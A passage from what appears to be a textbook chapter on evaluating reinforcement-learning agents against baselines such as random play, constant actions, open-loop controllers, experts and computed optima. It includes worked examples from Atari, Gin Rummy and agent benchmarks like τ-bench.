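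A random agent ignores what it observes and picks each action with equal probability, so $\pi_{\text{rand}}(a \mid o) = 1/|A|$ for every observation $o$ and each of the $|A|$ available actions. Its average return is a measure of how much an agent can earn without skill in a given environment.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the trained agent. Fix the environment, the distribution of starting situations, the episode limit and the way of counting the score.
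2. Build a random agent with the same interface as the trained one, so that it chooses from the same actions, equally often, and each choice lasts equally long.
3. Run both agents for many episodes and record the returns.
4. Subtract the random agent's average return from the trained agent's.
5. Compute a confidence interval for the difference, using the standard error $\sqrt{SE_{\text{agent}}^2 + SE_{\text{rand}}^2}$.

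If the whole interval lies above zero, the tester can reject the hypothesis that the agent does no better than random play, $J(\pi) \le J(\pi_{\text{rand}})$.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, report an example of each outcome. They studied agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will show next. They froze the finished world models, trained new policies entirely inside them, and had each policy play 20 episodes of the real game. In Breakout, the policy trained inside the DreamerV3 agent's world model averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The published average for random play is 1.7. If that average is treated as exact, the difference is 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 8.3, so the policy had learned something. In Boxing, the corresponding policy averaged −0.7, with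 a standard deviation of 5.3, while random play averages 0.1. The interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to 1.7, so these 20 episodes give no reason to think that the policy had learned anything.

### How the random agent acts

"Uniformly random" leaves several choices open, and they can change the random agent's score a lot.

One choice is how often the agent draws a new action. In the experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, the random agent drew one on every frame, 60 times a second, while the learning agents chose an action every five frames. Suppose an action moves a character one step left or right per frame, and a random agent draws a new direction every $k$ frames. After $n$ frames it has made $n/k$ independent moves of $k$ steps each, so its typical distance from the start is

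$$k\sqrt{n/k} = \sqrt{nk}.$$

After 600 frames (ten seconds), this distance is about 24 steps if the agent draws a random action on every frame, and 55 if it draws one on every fifth frame and holds it in between. The second agent would score higher in a game that rewards covering ground, although both choose their actions at random. Some of a learning agent's lead over a random agent that draws on every frame could therefore come from holding its actions longer.

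In CartPole the effect goes the other way. A random agent that draws a new action on every step keeps the pole up for about 22 steps on average. A constant push in one direction topples the pole in about nine steps. If the agent draws only every ten steps, its first draw usually decides the whole episode, and its average falls to about nine. Many Atari set-ups also repeat each chosen action for several frames, or sometimes repeat the previous action at random. The random agent has to play with the same repetition as the trained agent, or the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of repetition.

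Published scores for random play differ noticeably. The 2012 column below comes from Bellemare and colleagues. The 2015 column is Lu and colleagues' reprint of scores from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which made Atari games a standard test for deep networks.

| Game | Random score, 2012 | Random score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.5 | 1.7 |
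| Boxing | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Alien | 102.0 | 227.8 |
| Demon Attack | 289.3 | 152.1 |
| Crazy Climber | 2,335.4 | 10,780.5 |
| Private Eye | −754.0 | 24.9 |

The two set-ups differ in more than one way. For example, the 2012 agents chose from all 18 joystick actions in every game, while the 2015 network had outputs only for the actions valid in the game being played. The scores alone can't show which difference matters most. In Private Eye, the choice of random baseline can even change whether an agent beats random play. An agent that scores 0 beats the 2012 random agent by 754 points but loses to the 2015 one by 25.

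The treatment of illegal moves matters in the same way in board games. Many game-playing agents use a mask, a filter that removes illegal moves before the agent chooses. In noughts and crosses, a random agent with a mask wins about 58% of games when it moves first against an opponent who plays random legal moves. If the random agent has no mask and an illegal move forfeits the game, it has a 7/9 chance of choosing a free square on its second turn and a 5/9 chance on its third. It therefore places three marks, the minimum needed to win, in only 43% of games. If the trained agent has a mask and the random agent doesn't, part of the measured difference comes from the mask.

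For continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, the tester has to choose a range, because there is no uniform distribution over an unlimited one. Half Cheetah has six motors, each of which takes a number between −1 and 1, and its standard reward subtracts a tenth of the sum of the squares of these numbers at every step. A uniform draw from this range has a mean square of 1/3, so random play loses $0.1 \times 6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2$ points per step, or 200 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the tester instead draws from −10 to 10, which is also "uniformly random" in some sense, and the program clips the result to the permitted range, 90% of draws end up at one of the two extremes. The motors then mostly run at full power in one direction or the other, and the penalty rises to 560 points.

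### Other ways of playing blind

An agent that beats random play may still be ignoring its observations. Besides a random agent, the study by Bellemare and colleagues included two other kinds of agent that ignore their observations.

The researchers used 55 Atari games. They tuned the learning algorithms on five and picked the other 50 at random from a list of 123 suitable games. The five learning agents predate deep reinforcement learning on Atari. Each estimated the value of an action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as which colours appeared where on the screen, and each used a different set of features. In each trial, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. The researchers averaged the results of 30 trials. Episodes lasted at most five minutes of play.

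The comparison agents were these:

- Random drew a new action on every frame.
- Const held one action for the whole episode. The researchers tried all 18 actions and reported the best score in each game.
- Perturb chose one fixed action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Again they reported the best of the 18 versions.

Learning agents did better than all of these in 40 of the 55 games. (The 40 appear to include Skiing, where the best learner and the blind agents all scored 0.0.) Of the other 15, Const scored highest in nine, Perturb in four and Random in two, Asteroids and Video Pinball. So the best learner beat Random in 52 games, but in 13 of those it lost to an agent that mostly or only held down one button. Anyone who compared the learners with Random alone would have counted these 13 games as successes.

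In Freeway, one of the 13 games, the player guides a chicken across a road full of cars and scores only on reaching the other side. Random play moves the chicken back and forth and averaged 0.0, while the learners averaged between 11.3 and 19.1. That gap is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because Const scored 21.0, presumably by holding the joystick up, and Perturb scored 22.5.

In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing. These games deduct points for playing badly, so an agent that refuses to play keeps its score at 0. In Tennis it can do this by refusing to serve, and the game then never ends unless there is a time limit. All five learners averaged −0.1 or −0.2 in Tennis, almost 24 points better than random play's −24.0, apparently by learning to avoid the game. Bellemare and colleagues note that simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing points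 in Tennis, while winning a point takes something fairly elaborate.

It is therefore worth running a Const agent for each action, at least when there are few actions, and, if the environment allows it, an agent that does nothing. These baselines don't cover every way to play without using the screen. If the game unfolds identically each time, an agent can score well by memorising a long sequence of button presses.

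### The normalised score

A lead of 100 points over random play would be huge in Boxing and negligible in Crazy Climber. Researchers need a common scale to compare or average results across games.

Bellemare and colleagues first tried dividing each score by the absolute value of the random agent's average. In Freeway, where that average is close to 0, this turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. In Asteroids, no learner got a ratio above 1. The ratio also changes if a constant is added to every score. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and random play averages −20.7, so an agent that averages 0 gets a ratio of $0/20.7 = 0$. If 21 were added to every score, the same agent would average 21, random play would average 0.3, and the ratio would be 70.

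They then tried rescaling scores with all 37 blind agents, counting one Const and one Perturb agent for each action. The lowest blind score became 0 and the highest became 1. This solved the problem in Freeway but not in Zaxxon, where the best blind agent averaged 2 points and one learner averaged 3,365. If the lowest blind score was 0, the learner's rescaled score is almost 1,700. Bellemare and colleagues found that this single game made the learner look far better on average across all games.

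A third scale ran from 0 for the worst learning agent to 1 for the best. Its scores can't become huge, but their meaning depends on which agents are compared. In Venture, the best learning agent got 1.0 for 66 points, far below a human's score, because the other four scored 0.

Mnih and colleagues used random play and a human player as the two fixed points, and this became the standard. The formula follows from asking for a straight-line rescaling $z = ax + b$ that maps the random agent's average $r$ to 0 and the human's average $h$ to 1:

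$$ar + b = 0, \qquad ah + b = 1.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $a = 1/(h - r)$, and then $b = -r/(h - r)$, so

$$z = \frac{x - r}{h - r} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

Where the count starts no longer matters, because any constant added to all three scores cancels. The human reference score in Pong is 14.6, so the agent that averages 0 gets $20.7/35.3 \approx 0.59$ under both ways of counting.

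The next table applies the formula to three invented agents, using the published references.

| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Agent ÷ random | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.014 |

The Breakout agent's score is exactly halfway between the random and human scores: $(16.1 - 1.7)/(30.5 - 1.7) = 14.4/28.8$. In Private Eye, a score of 1,000 is forty times the random score but closes only 1.4% of the gap between random and human play. Three of the four agents that Lu and colleagues retrained on this game scored exactly 100 in every test episode, which is the small reward available in the opening scene. Their score is four times the random score, but their normalised score is only 0.001.

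The human in Boxing beat random play by only 12 points, so each extra point adds 0.083 to the normalised score, compared with 0.000014 in Private Eye. An average over games therefore depends mostly on those in which the human had a small lead over random play. Only one of the three agents in the table outscored the human, yet the mean of their scores is 2.9, almost three times "human level", while the median is 0.5.

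Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of the human's normalised score as human level, and their network reached it in 29 of 49 games. Their human was a professional games tester, whereas Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played an Atari game. In Seaquest, the professional averaged 42,054.7 points and the beginner 156. The best learner in the 2012 study averaged 664.8, which is a normalised score of 11.6 against the beginner and about 0.014 against the professional.

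The random reference matters less in most games but can still change the normalised score. An agent that averages 20,000 in Crazy Climber has a normalised score of 0.37 if random play averages 10,780.5, as in the 2015 data, and 0.53 if it averages 2,335.4, as in the 2012 data. Both scores use the professional's score of 35,829.4 as the human reference. Normalised scores are comparable only if they use the same two references.

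### When the reference does worse than random play

The formula assumes $h > r$. If the reference player scores lower than the random agent, the denominator is negative and better agents get lower normalised scores.

Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, ran into this on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels for each episode. Their reference was a trained agent instead of a human, and in two games, heist and maze, it scored below random play. The reference averaged 0.81 in heist, and the new agent they were testing averaged 2.12. If random play averaged 1.5, for example, the new agent's normalised score would be

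$$\frac{2.12 - 1.5}{0.81 - 1.5} \approx -0.9,$$

while an agent that averaged only 0.5 would get +1.4.

Human reference scores can cause the same problem. The beginner in the 2012 study averaged −2 in Boxing, slightly below Random's −1.5, so the best learner, with 44 points, would have a normalised score of around −90.

Mittal and Lee switched to a Z-score, which is the agent's average score minus the reference's average, divided by the standard deviation of the reference's scores. A standard deviation is never negative, so better agents always get higher Z-scores. However, a Z-score of 0 means that the agent's average equals the reference's, and the scale doesn't show where random play falls. In heist, an agent could have a positive Z-score and still be worse than random. A simple precaution is to check that the reference beats random play by a clear margin before dividing by the difference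 between their scores, and to report raw scores for any game where it doesn't.

### Finding broken training and broken scoring

The comparison takes little time because a random agent needs no training and hardly any computation. The 2012 Atari emulator could run up to 6,000 frames per second, so a five-minute episode took as little as three seconds, and 100 episodes of random play took about five minutes.

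Comparing a trained agent with random play catches some basic mistakes. If the two score the same, the evaluation program may have loaded the wrong weights or mixed up the numbering of the actions, or training may have failed. Lu and colleagues retrained an agent called TWISTER on Freeway, and it scored 0.0 in every test episode, the same as random play, although its published score is 32. According to them, it failed because an agent gets no reward in Freeway until it completes a crossing, and this one never completed one. They trained it only once, so the failure may be due to an unlucky training seed.

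A score well below random play is a stronger warning, because an agent that had learned nothing should not do that badly. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the frozen world model of an agent called STORM, and these policies scored below the published random average in 21 of 26 games. In 13 games they scored exactly 0 in all 20 episodes, including Crazy Climber, where random play averages 10,780.5. The policies may have been stuck on a single action, though this is only a guess. The best Const agent in the 2012 study, which always repeated one action, also scored 0 in Crazy Climber, Gopher, H.E.R.O., Krull and Kung-Fu Master, as the STORM policies did. Lu and colleagues also saw that STORM's world model responded poorly to the player's actions in Pong, and a policy trained in such a world would learn little about which actions are better.

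Random play can also test the scoring program. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, had GPT-4 write programs that look at images of a task and decide whether the agent has completed a step, such as picking up a key. They ran each program on two episodes by an expert and 100 by a random agent. The program had to report success in both expert episodes and in fewer than a set percentage of the random ones. Otherwise, GPT-4 had to try again. The random episodes are necessary because a program that always reports success would pass the expert test. The test is still fairly coarse with 100 random episodes, because a program that wrongly reports success in 1% of such episodes has a 37% chance of showing no error.

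Venuto and colleagues also checked finished scoring programs on simulated robot-arm tasks with four policies of known rank: an expert, an expert with 30% of its actions replaced by random ones, an expert with 50% replaced, and a fully random policy. When the arm had to sort blocks into a marked area, the scores clearly separated all four. In two other tasks, the expert and the 30% version scored similarly, and both scored well above the other two. Mixing in random actions is an easy way to check whether a score rises with skill over its whole range. It wouldn't reveal a flaw that only a skilled agent could exploit, because random actions are unlikely to trigger it.

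### What a pass leaves open

An agent that beats random play may still be far from the best possible policy. In the 2012 study, the best learner averaged 5.2 points in Breakout, compared with 1.5 for Random and 3.0 for the best Const agent. A planning program that could save the game and try out moves in advance averaged 364.4 under the same time limit.

The comparison is just as uninformative about rare failures. The CartPole agent in He and colleagues' study had a 3% failure rate and scored about 474 points more than random play, while an agent that never dropped the pole would have scored 478 more. Both would pass any realistic test against random play by an enormous margin, so the test would not distinguish them. The comparison also doesn't show whether an agent meets written requirements. The robot policies that Amir and colleagues examined would presumably all beat a robot driving at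 random, but nearly all of them broke at least one requirement.

Agents with a normalised score of 0 can also do very different amounts of harm, depending on the task. A random agent in CartPole drops a simulated pole, while a random agent driving a real car would crash it. For this reason, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) rejects random play as a reference for judging how much damage an agent does.

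They use two other references. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. In the building game Minecraft, it could be a world of randomly arranged blocks where a carefully built city used to be. An agent's performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

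$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

The condition means only that the agent is no better than having no agent when $\eta = 0$, but at $\eta = 1$ it means the agent has in effect undone everything of value that people had built.

Where random play falls between these two values depends on the environment. According to Marklund and colleagues, a random agent in Minecraft would almost certainly change very little, so its value would be slightly below the baseline and far above the orthogonal value. In an environment where random actions tend to do damage, its value could be close to the orthogonal value. Their small example is a 48-by-48 grid on which one cell is the best place to be and another the worst. The baseline value there is about 7.8, because without the agent a human keeps moving towards the best cell, and the orthogonal value is 0. Standing still from the beginning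 would be worth about 4.1. A random agent drifts only about three cells in ten steps, and later steps count for little because of discounting, so its value is probably a bit below 4.1, around the middle of the scale.

This means a tester can't read a normalised score of 0.1 as "slightly useful". In Journey Escape, random play averaged −18,201.7 points and the best learner averaged −8,441.0. The learner beat random play by almost 10,000 points, so its normalised score would be positive with any human reference above the random average. But an agent that did nothing scored 0, which was better than the learner's score.

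## Stronger points of comparison than random play

A stronger reference agent has some advantage that random play lacks, such as reacting to what it observes or planning ahead. If a trained agent outscores the reference agent, that advantage alone can't explain the trained agent's score. The reference agent's average return is also a lower bound on the best possible return $J(\pi^*)$, because the optimal policy scores at least as much as any other policy. In most environments, we know only such lower bounds on the optimal return.

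### Networks with random weights

An untrained neural network with random weights still reacts consistently to its observations. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, used such networks to measure how hard five small control tasks are. They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution and ran each network for 20 episodes. They tested 10,000 networks of each of three sizes, the largest with two hidden layers of four units.

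In CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks, which have no hidden layer, averaged above 195, the threshold for "solving" an older version of the task that stops after 200 steps. Each network computes a weighted sum of the four state numbers for each action and picks the action with the larger sum. Only the four differences between the weights affect the choice, so guessing a policy amounts to drawing four random numbers.

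If a share $p$ of random networks reaches some score, the chance that at least one of $N$ networks reaches it is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.03$, at least one of a hundred guesses succeeds about 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues ran all 10,000 of the simplest networks in about three minutes. A trained agent with a perfect CartPole score can balance the pole, but the score is poor evidence that the training algorithm is good.

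The other tasks are harder to guess. The table gives the results for networks with two hidden layers.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best of 10,000 networks | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 |

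An agent that averages −150 in Pendulum has clearly learned something from training, since the best of 10,000 guessed networks scored far lower. The "best" column is slightly too high because each winning score comes from only 20 episodes. The method also works poorly for large networks, such as those that play Atari games from the screen, because they have far too many weights to guess.

### Actions fixed in advance

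An open-loop policy decides on its actions without looking at any observations. The Atari agents that held down one button are the simplest case. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built a much better one for simulated walking and swimming robots. Each joint $i$ follows a wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

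where $q_i$ is the joint's target position, $a_i$ the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. One policy that solves the Swimmer task moves both of the robot's joints 0.62 times a second, with the second joint a twentieth of a cycle behind the first.

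An optimiser tuned these numbers, roughly a dozen per robot, using only the total return of each episode. The researchers compared the result with standard training algorithms, including PPO, a policy-gradient method, and SAC, an actor-critic method. Each algorithm trained for a million steps with ten seeds.

| Robot | Open-loop waves | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
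| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

(The PPO results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical in the paper, down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

A Half Cheetah agent that scores 1,770 has learned to run, but its score doesn't show that it uses its sensors. Even with three times the training budget, these waves reached only 4,003, well below SAC's 10,538. That gap doesn't prove that the task requires sensors, because in a deterministic simulator with a fixed start, blindly replaying the SAC agent's actions would earn exactly the same score.

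SAC's result on Hopper also gives a lower bound on the best possible score. The Hopper agent that He and colleagues tested averaged about 3,162 points, so if both studies used comparable versions of the simulator, the agent scored at least 20% below the optimum.

To test how much agents relied on their sensors, Raffin and colleagues made one sensor report a constant wrong value. The SAC agents' scores dropped quickly, while the waves were unaffected. SAC agents trained with noise on that sensor still performed well, which suggests that the ordinary agents had come to depend on a reading they didn't need. With a four-legged robot, SAC was faster than the waves in simulation (0.81 metres per second against 0.55) but barely moved the real robot (0.04 against 0.36), because its jerky commands did not transfer.

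The waves do benefit from some feedback, because a simple controller uses the joints' actual positions to turn target positions into motor torques. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, which is reasonable for real robots, but in the simulated tasks the trained agents had to produce torques directly.

### Looking ahead with random play

A tester can also use random play to find good actions. If the tester takes action $a$ in state $s$, plays randomly to the end, and repeats this many times, the average return estimates $Q^{\text{rand}}(s,a)$, the value of that action to a player who acts randomly afterwards. A player who always takes the action with the highest estimated value can do far better than one who plays randomly.

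Suppose a player chooses between two roads by comparing the average score random play would earn on each. The left road gives 1 point. The right road has two forks and gives 5 points, but only if the player picks the correct branch at both. Random play does this one time in four, so it averages 1.25 points on the right road, and the player correctly goes right. If the reward is only 3 points, the average falls to 0.75 and the player wrongly goes left. Looking one fork further ahead corrects the mistake, because random play averages 1.5 points after the correct first branch.

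Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, made this idea into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". At each step, it works as follows:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions.
2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end $m$ times and average the returns.
3. Commit to the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next step.

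With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T A^k m$ episodes, or

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H} \text{ steps}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. Trying every sequence of actions would take $A^T$ episodes, so a task with a small effective horizon is much easier than its length suggests. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game in which random play scores practically nothing, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. GORP needs to look only one action ahead there, with up to about 25,000 random playouts per action.

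Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact optima for 155 deterministic environments, mostly shortened Atari games and Procgen levels. In 104 of them, taking the action with the highest random-play value was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Much of what PPO achieves on such benchmarks therefore requires little planning. An agent that only matches GORP with $k = 1$ has not shown more foresight than can be gained by trying each action and then playing randomly.

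GORP memorises a fixed sequence of actions, so a little randomness easily makes it fail. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) modified the same 155 environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP solved 26 of them, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, the value-based algorithm that Mnih and colleagues had used on Atari. A new version called SQIRL, which trains a neural network to predict the returns of random play, solved 69. The researchers had to tune $k$ and $m$ for each environment, so SQIRL takes considerable work to use as a reference.

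### Hand-written controllers

Many practical tasks already have a hand-written controller. An agent that can't beat it may not be worth deploying, even if it scores far above random play.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested six training algorithms on a simulated cloud-computing task. Every 15 seconds, the agent decides how many copies of a web service to run. Each copy costs money, but with too few the service becomes slow or returns errors, which counts as a violation. The reference was the standard rule in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services:

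$$\text{new copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{processor use in \%}}{70} \right\rceil.$$

If three copies are running at 90%, the rule asks for $\lceil 3.86 \rceil = 4$.

The rule was the cheapest of the controllers that kept violations within an acceptable limit, under all six traffic patterns. Agents trained with the DDPG algorithm cost less, but they always ran a single copy and caused hundreds of violations on most patterns. Learning helped most on traffic with sudden bursts, where PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule (13.7 against 30.0) at 24% higher cost. Random play averaged 33.4 violations on this pattern, only slightly more than the rule, but cost more than twice as much as the rule.

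This result is weaker evidence against deep reinforcement learning than it may seem. The agents' reward penalized one violation as much as running 100 copies for one step, so they had good reason to run extra copies rather than minimize cost alone. They also trained for only 50,000 steps, all on one traffic pattern. The violation counts are best treated as relative, because Zhang and colleagues define them as numbers of steps but report up to 989 in episodes of 240 steps. Still, a study that compared these agents only with random play would have reported large savings on every pattern.

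At a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, hand-written programs achieved more than four times the median score of learned agents (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, 2023). The organisers attribute this partly to strategies such as "Find Minetown" (*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, 2022). Programmers who know the game can code these strategies directly, whereas an agent has to discover them from rare rewards.

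### An expert for Gin Rummy

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, give a clear example from the card game Gin Rummy of how misleading a weak opponent can be. Two players draw and discard cards to collect runs and sets, and the value of a player's leftover cards is called deadwood. A player with at most ten points of deadwood may end the round by "knocking", and a player with none can declare "gin" for a bonus.

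The researchers wrote a fixed expert program. It calculates exactly how to arrange its hand with the least deadwood, and follows simple rules for everything else. It takes the face-up card only if this lowers its deadwood, discards whichever card leaves the least deadwood, and knocks as soon as it can. It doesn't try to guess the opponent's cards.

The trained agents beat random play in over 99% of games, but the researchers report that the expert beat these agents in 70 to 99% of games. The lower figure is slightly too high, because the strongest agent won 34.2% of its games against the expert, so the expert won at most 65.8%.

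| Agent | Wins against the expert | Wins against the earlier champion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million steps | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| TRPO, 2 million steps | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Earlier champion | about 30% | – |
| Final agent | 34.2% | 51.4% |

TRPO is an algorithm that strictly limits how much each update can change the policy. The "earlier champion" is the researchers' best previous agent, trained largely against copies of itself. The final agent combines every training method the researchers found helpful.

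Random play is useless for ranking players at this level, because the expert beat it in 99.5% of games, hardly more often than the agents it defeats. Comparison with the expert also shows that the agents have room to improve. The expert uses only its own hand and the top discard, both of which the agents can see, and it would win about half its games against a copy of itself. The agents therefore have enough information to win about half their games against the expert, well above their current 34%. This gap doesn't measure their distance from perfect play, because the expert isn't perfect.

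#### Why past copies are weak opponents

Developers often measure progress by playing an agent against its earlier versions. An agent evenly matched with its copies wins about half its games at any skill level. Each new version can beat the last without being stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to the first. Versions of one agent also tend to share weaknesses, so they rarely exploit each other's mistakes.

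In the table, the TRPO agent and the final agent score almost the same against the champion, at 50.5% and 51.4%, but are nearly 12 points apart against the expert. The TRPO agent roughly matched the champion in direct play but did worse against the expert than the champion did. The smaller tests used 400 to 600 games, so their figures are uncertain by around four points, which is too little to explain the 12-point gap.

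#### Keeping the expert out of training

Kelidari and colleagues never let an agent practise against the expert or learn from its games. The expert follows fixed rules, so an agent trained against it could learn to exploit the expert's predictable moves, such as knocking at the first opportunity. A high win rate would then show only that the agent could beat this particular program.

But the expert did influence which version of each agent the researchers kept. They tested each agent at intervals during training and saved the version that won most often against the expert. Over nine runs, the best version's win rate was on average 2.5 percentage points higher than the last version's. Luck alone could produce such a gap. If ten versions all had a true win rate of 30% and each played 500 games, the best result would typically be about three points above the average.

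The researchers measured the chosen version again over 2,000 games. If these were new games, they remove the luck from its score, but the selection still favours, among versions of equal general strength, the one whose style happens to suit this expert. The 34.2% is therefore probably a little higher than the agent would score against other opponents of the same strength. Kelidari and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures "carry the optimism of a chosen maximum". A second expert not used in the selection would give a less biased test.

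### Human players

A human's score shows what someone can achieve from the same screen, and most readers find it easier to interpret than a program's score. But human scores vary widely. In Seaquest, the professional games tester scored about 270 times as many points as the beginner. People also improve with practice, so a human score is a fixed reference only if it is recorded once and left unchanged.

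Human players are also slow. The Gin Rummy expert program plays 600 games in about two minutes, while a person who needed five minutes per game would take 50 hours. Human scores therefore often come from a few people playing fairly few games. An agent that beats these scores may still be far from optimal. In Boxing, for example, the professional averaged 12.1 points, but the best learning agent of 2012 had already averaged 44.

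### Computable optima

In small environments, a program can calculate the best possible policy, so the tester can measure exactly how far the agent falls short of it. Laidlaw and colleagues solved 155 deterministic environments this way, and found that PPO reached the optimum in 95 of them and DQN in 117.

In games with hidden cards, the usual target is an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average when the players take turns in each position. Its exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent could win from it per game, is zero. Kelidari and colleagues computed a strategy with an exploitability of 0.026 for Leduc Hold'em, a tiny version of poker. Random play lost about 0.78 per game against this strategy. An agent trained by playing itself lost 0.085, about 89% less than random play. An agent trained with another standard method, which the researchers didn't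 tune for the game, lost 0.71.

Parity with an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee good play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy picks each move at random a third of the time. An agent that always plays rock breaks even against it on average, but loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper. To rule out such a weakness, the tester has to compute the agent's exploitability by searching for the opponent that beats it most heavily.

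### Agents that do nothing

The Atari agents that did well by refusing to play have a counterpart among language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which such an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. A grading program then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one.

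Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never replies can also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on the language model GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

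*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the results of 14 models on 50 airline tasks. An agent that did nothing would pass 19 of them (38%). At least seven of the models did worse, including OpenAI's o3 with 20%. These models were not necessarily useless, since they presumably completed some tasks that required action and made forbidden changes in others. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. Depending on how many of the 19 these included, it completed anywhere from 8 to 27 of the 31 tasks that required action. Readers can't tell how many from the overall score, so testers should report results separately for tasks that require action and tasks that don't.

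The problem has persisted since it was discovered. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the official grading program passes an empty run on 5 of 115 shop tasks. In the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks on which doing nothing still passes the database comparison.

A fixed script is the next stronger baseline after an agent that does nothing. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), which examines ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, recommends reporting an open-loop script's score beside every success rate. Such scripts are worth trying wherever a benchmark lists the permitted actions or puts objects in predictable places.

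### When no strong reference is available

Strong references can take a lot of work to produce, and for many tasks they don't exist. Nobody has computed the optimum for Hopper, and a good hand-written expert requires someone who understands the task well. These are fair reasons not to require an expert or an optimum every time, but several of the references above take little work. An idle agent needs no development. Tuning the open-loop waves for Half Cheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 30 minutes on a graphics processor.

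Where no expert exists, Kelidari and colleagues suggest the strongest available heuristic, a saved version of the agent, or a pool of saved agents ranked by their results against each other. The reference must stay the same throughout the comparison, and the developers should choose it before they start tuning. Otherwise, they may choose, perhaps unintentionally, the opponent that makes their agent look best. A saved version of the agent may share its weaknesses, so a pool of agents trained by different methods is safer.

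Another option is to test the training method on a smaller version of the task whose optimum can be computed. This can expose a method that fails on the smaller version, but success there may not carry over to the full task. The self-play agent came close to parity in Leduc Hold'em, while the best Gin Rummy agent won only about a third of its games against an expert that did not play optimally.

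## Watching episodes and explaining single decisions

A score measures how well an agent did but doesn't show how it played. For example, replaying one of the unsuccessful episodes of Gros and colleagues' grid-world agent would show within seconds whether it had stood still or walked in circles.

### Choosing and replaying episodes

Randomly chosen episodes show ordinary behaviour but few failures. If an agent fails in 3% of episodes, as He and colleagues' CartPole agent did, ten random replays have only a 26% chance of including a failure. Sorting 100 recorded episodes from lowest to highest return puts the failures first, but a reviewer who watches only the worst episodes will think the agent much less reliable than it is. It therefore makes sense to watch some random episodes and some of the worst.

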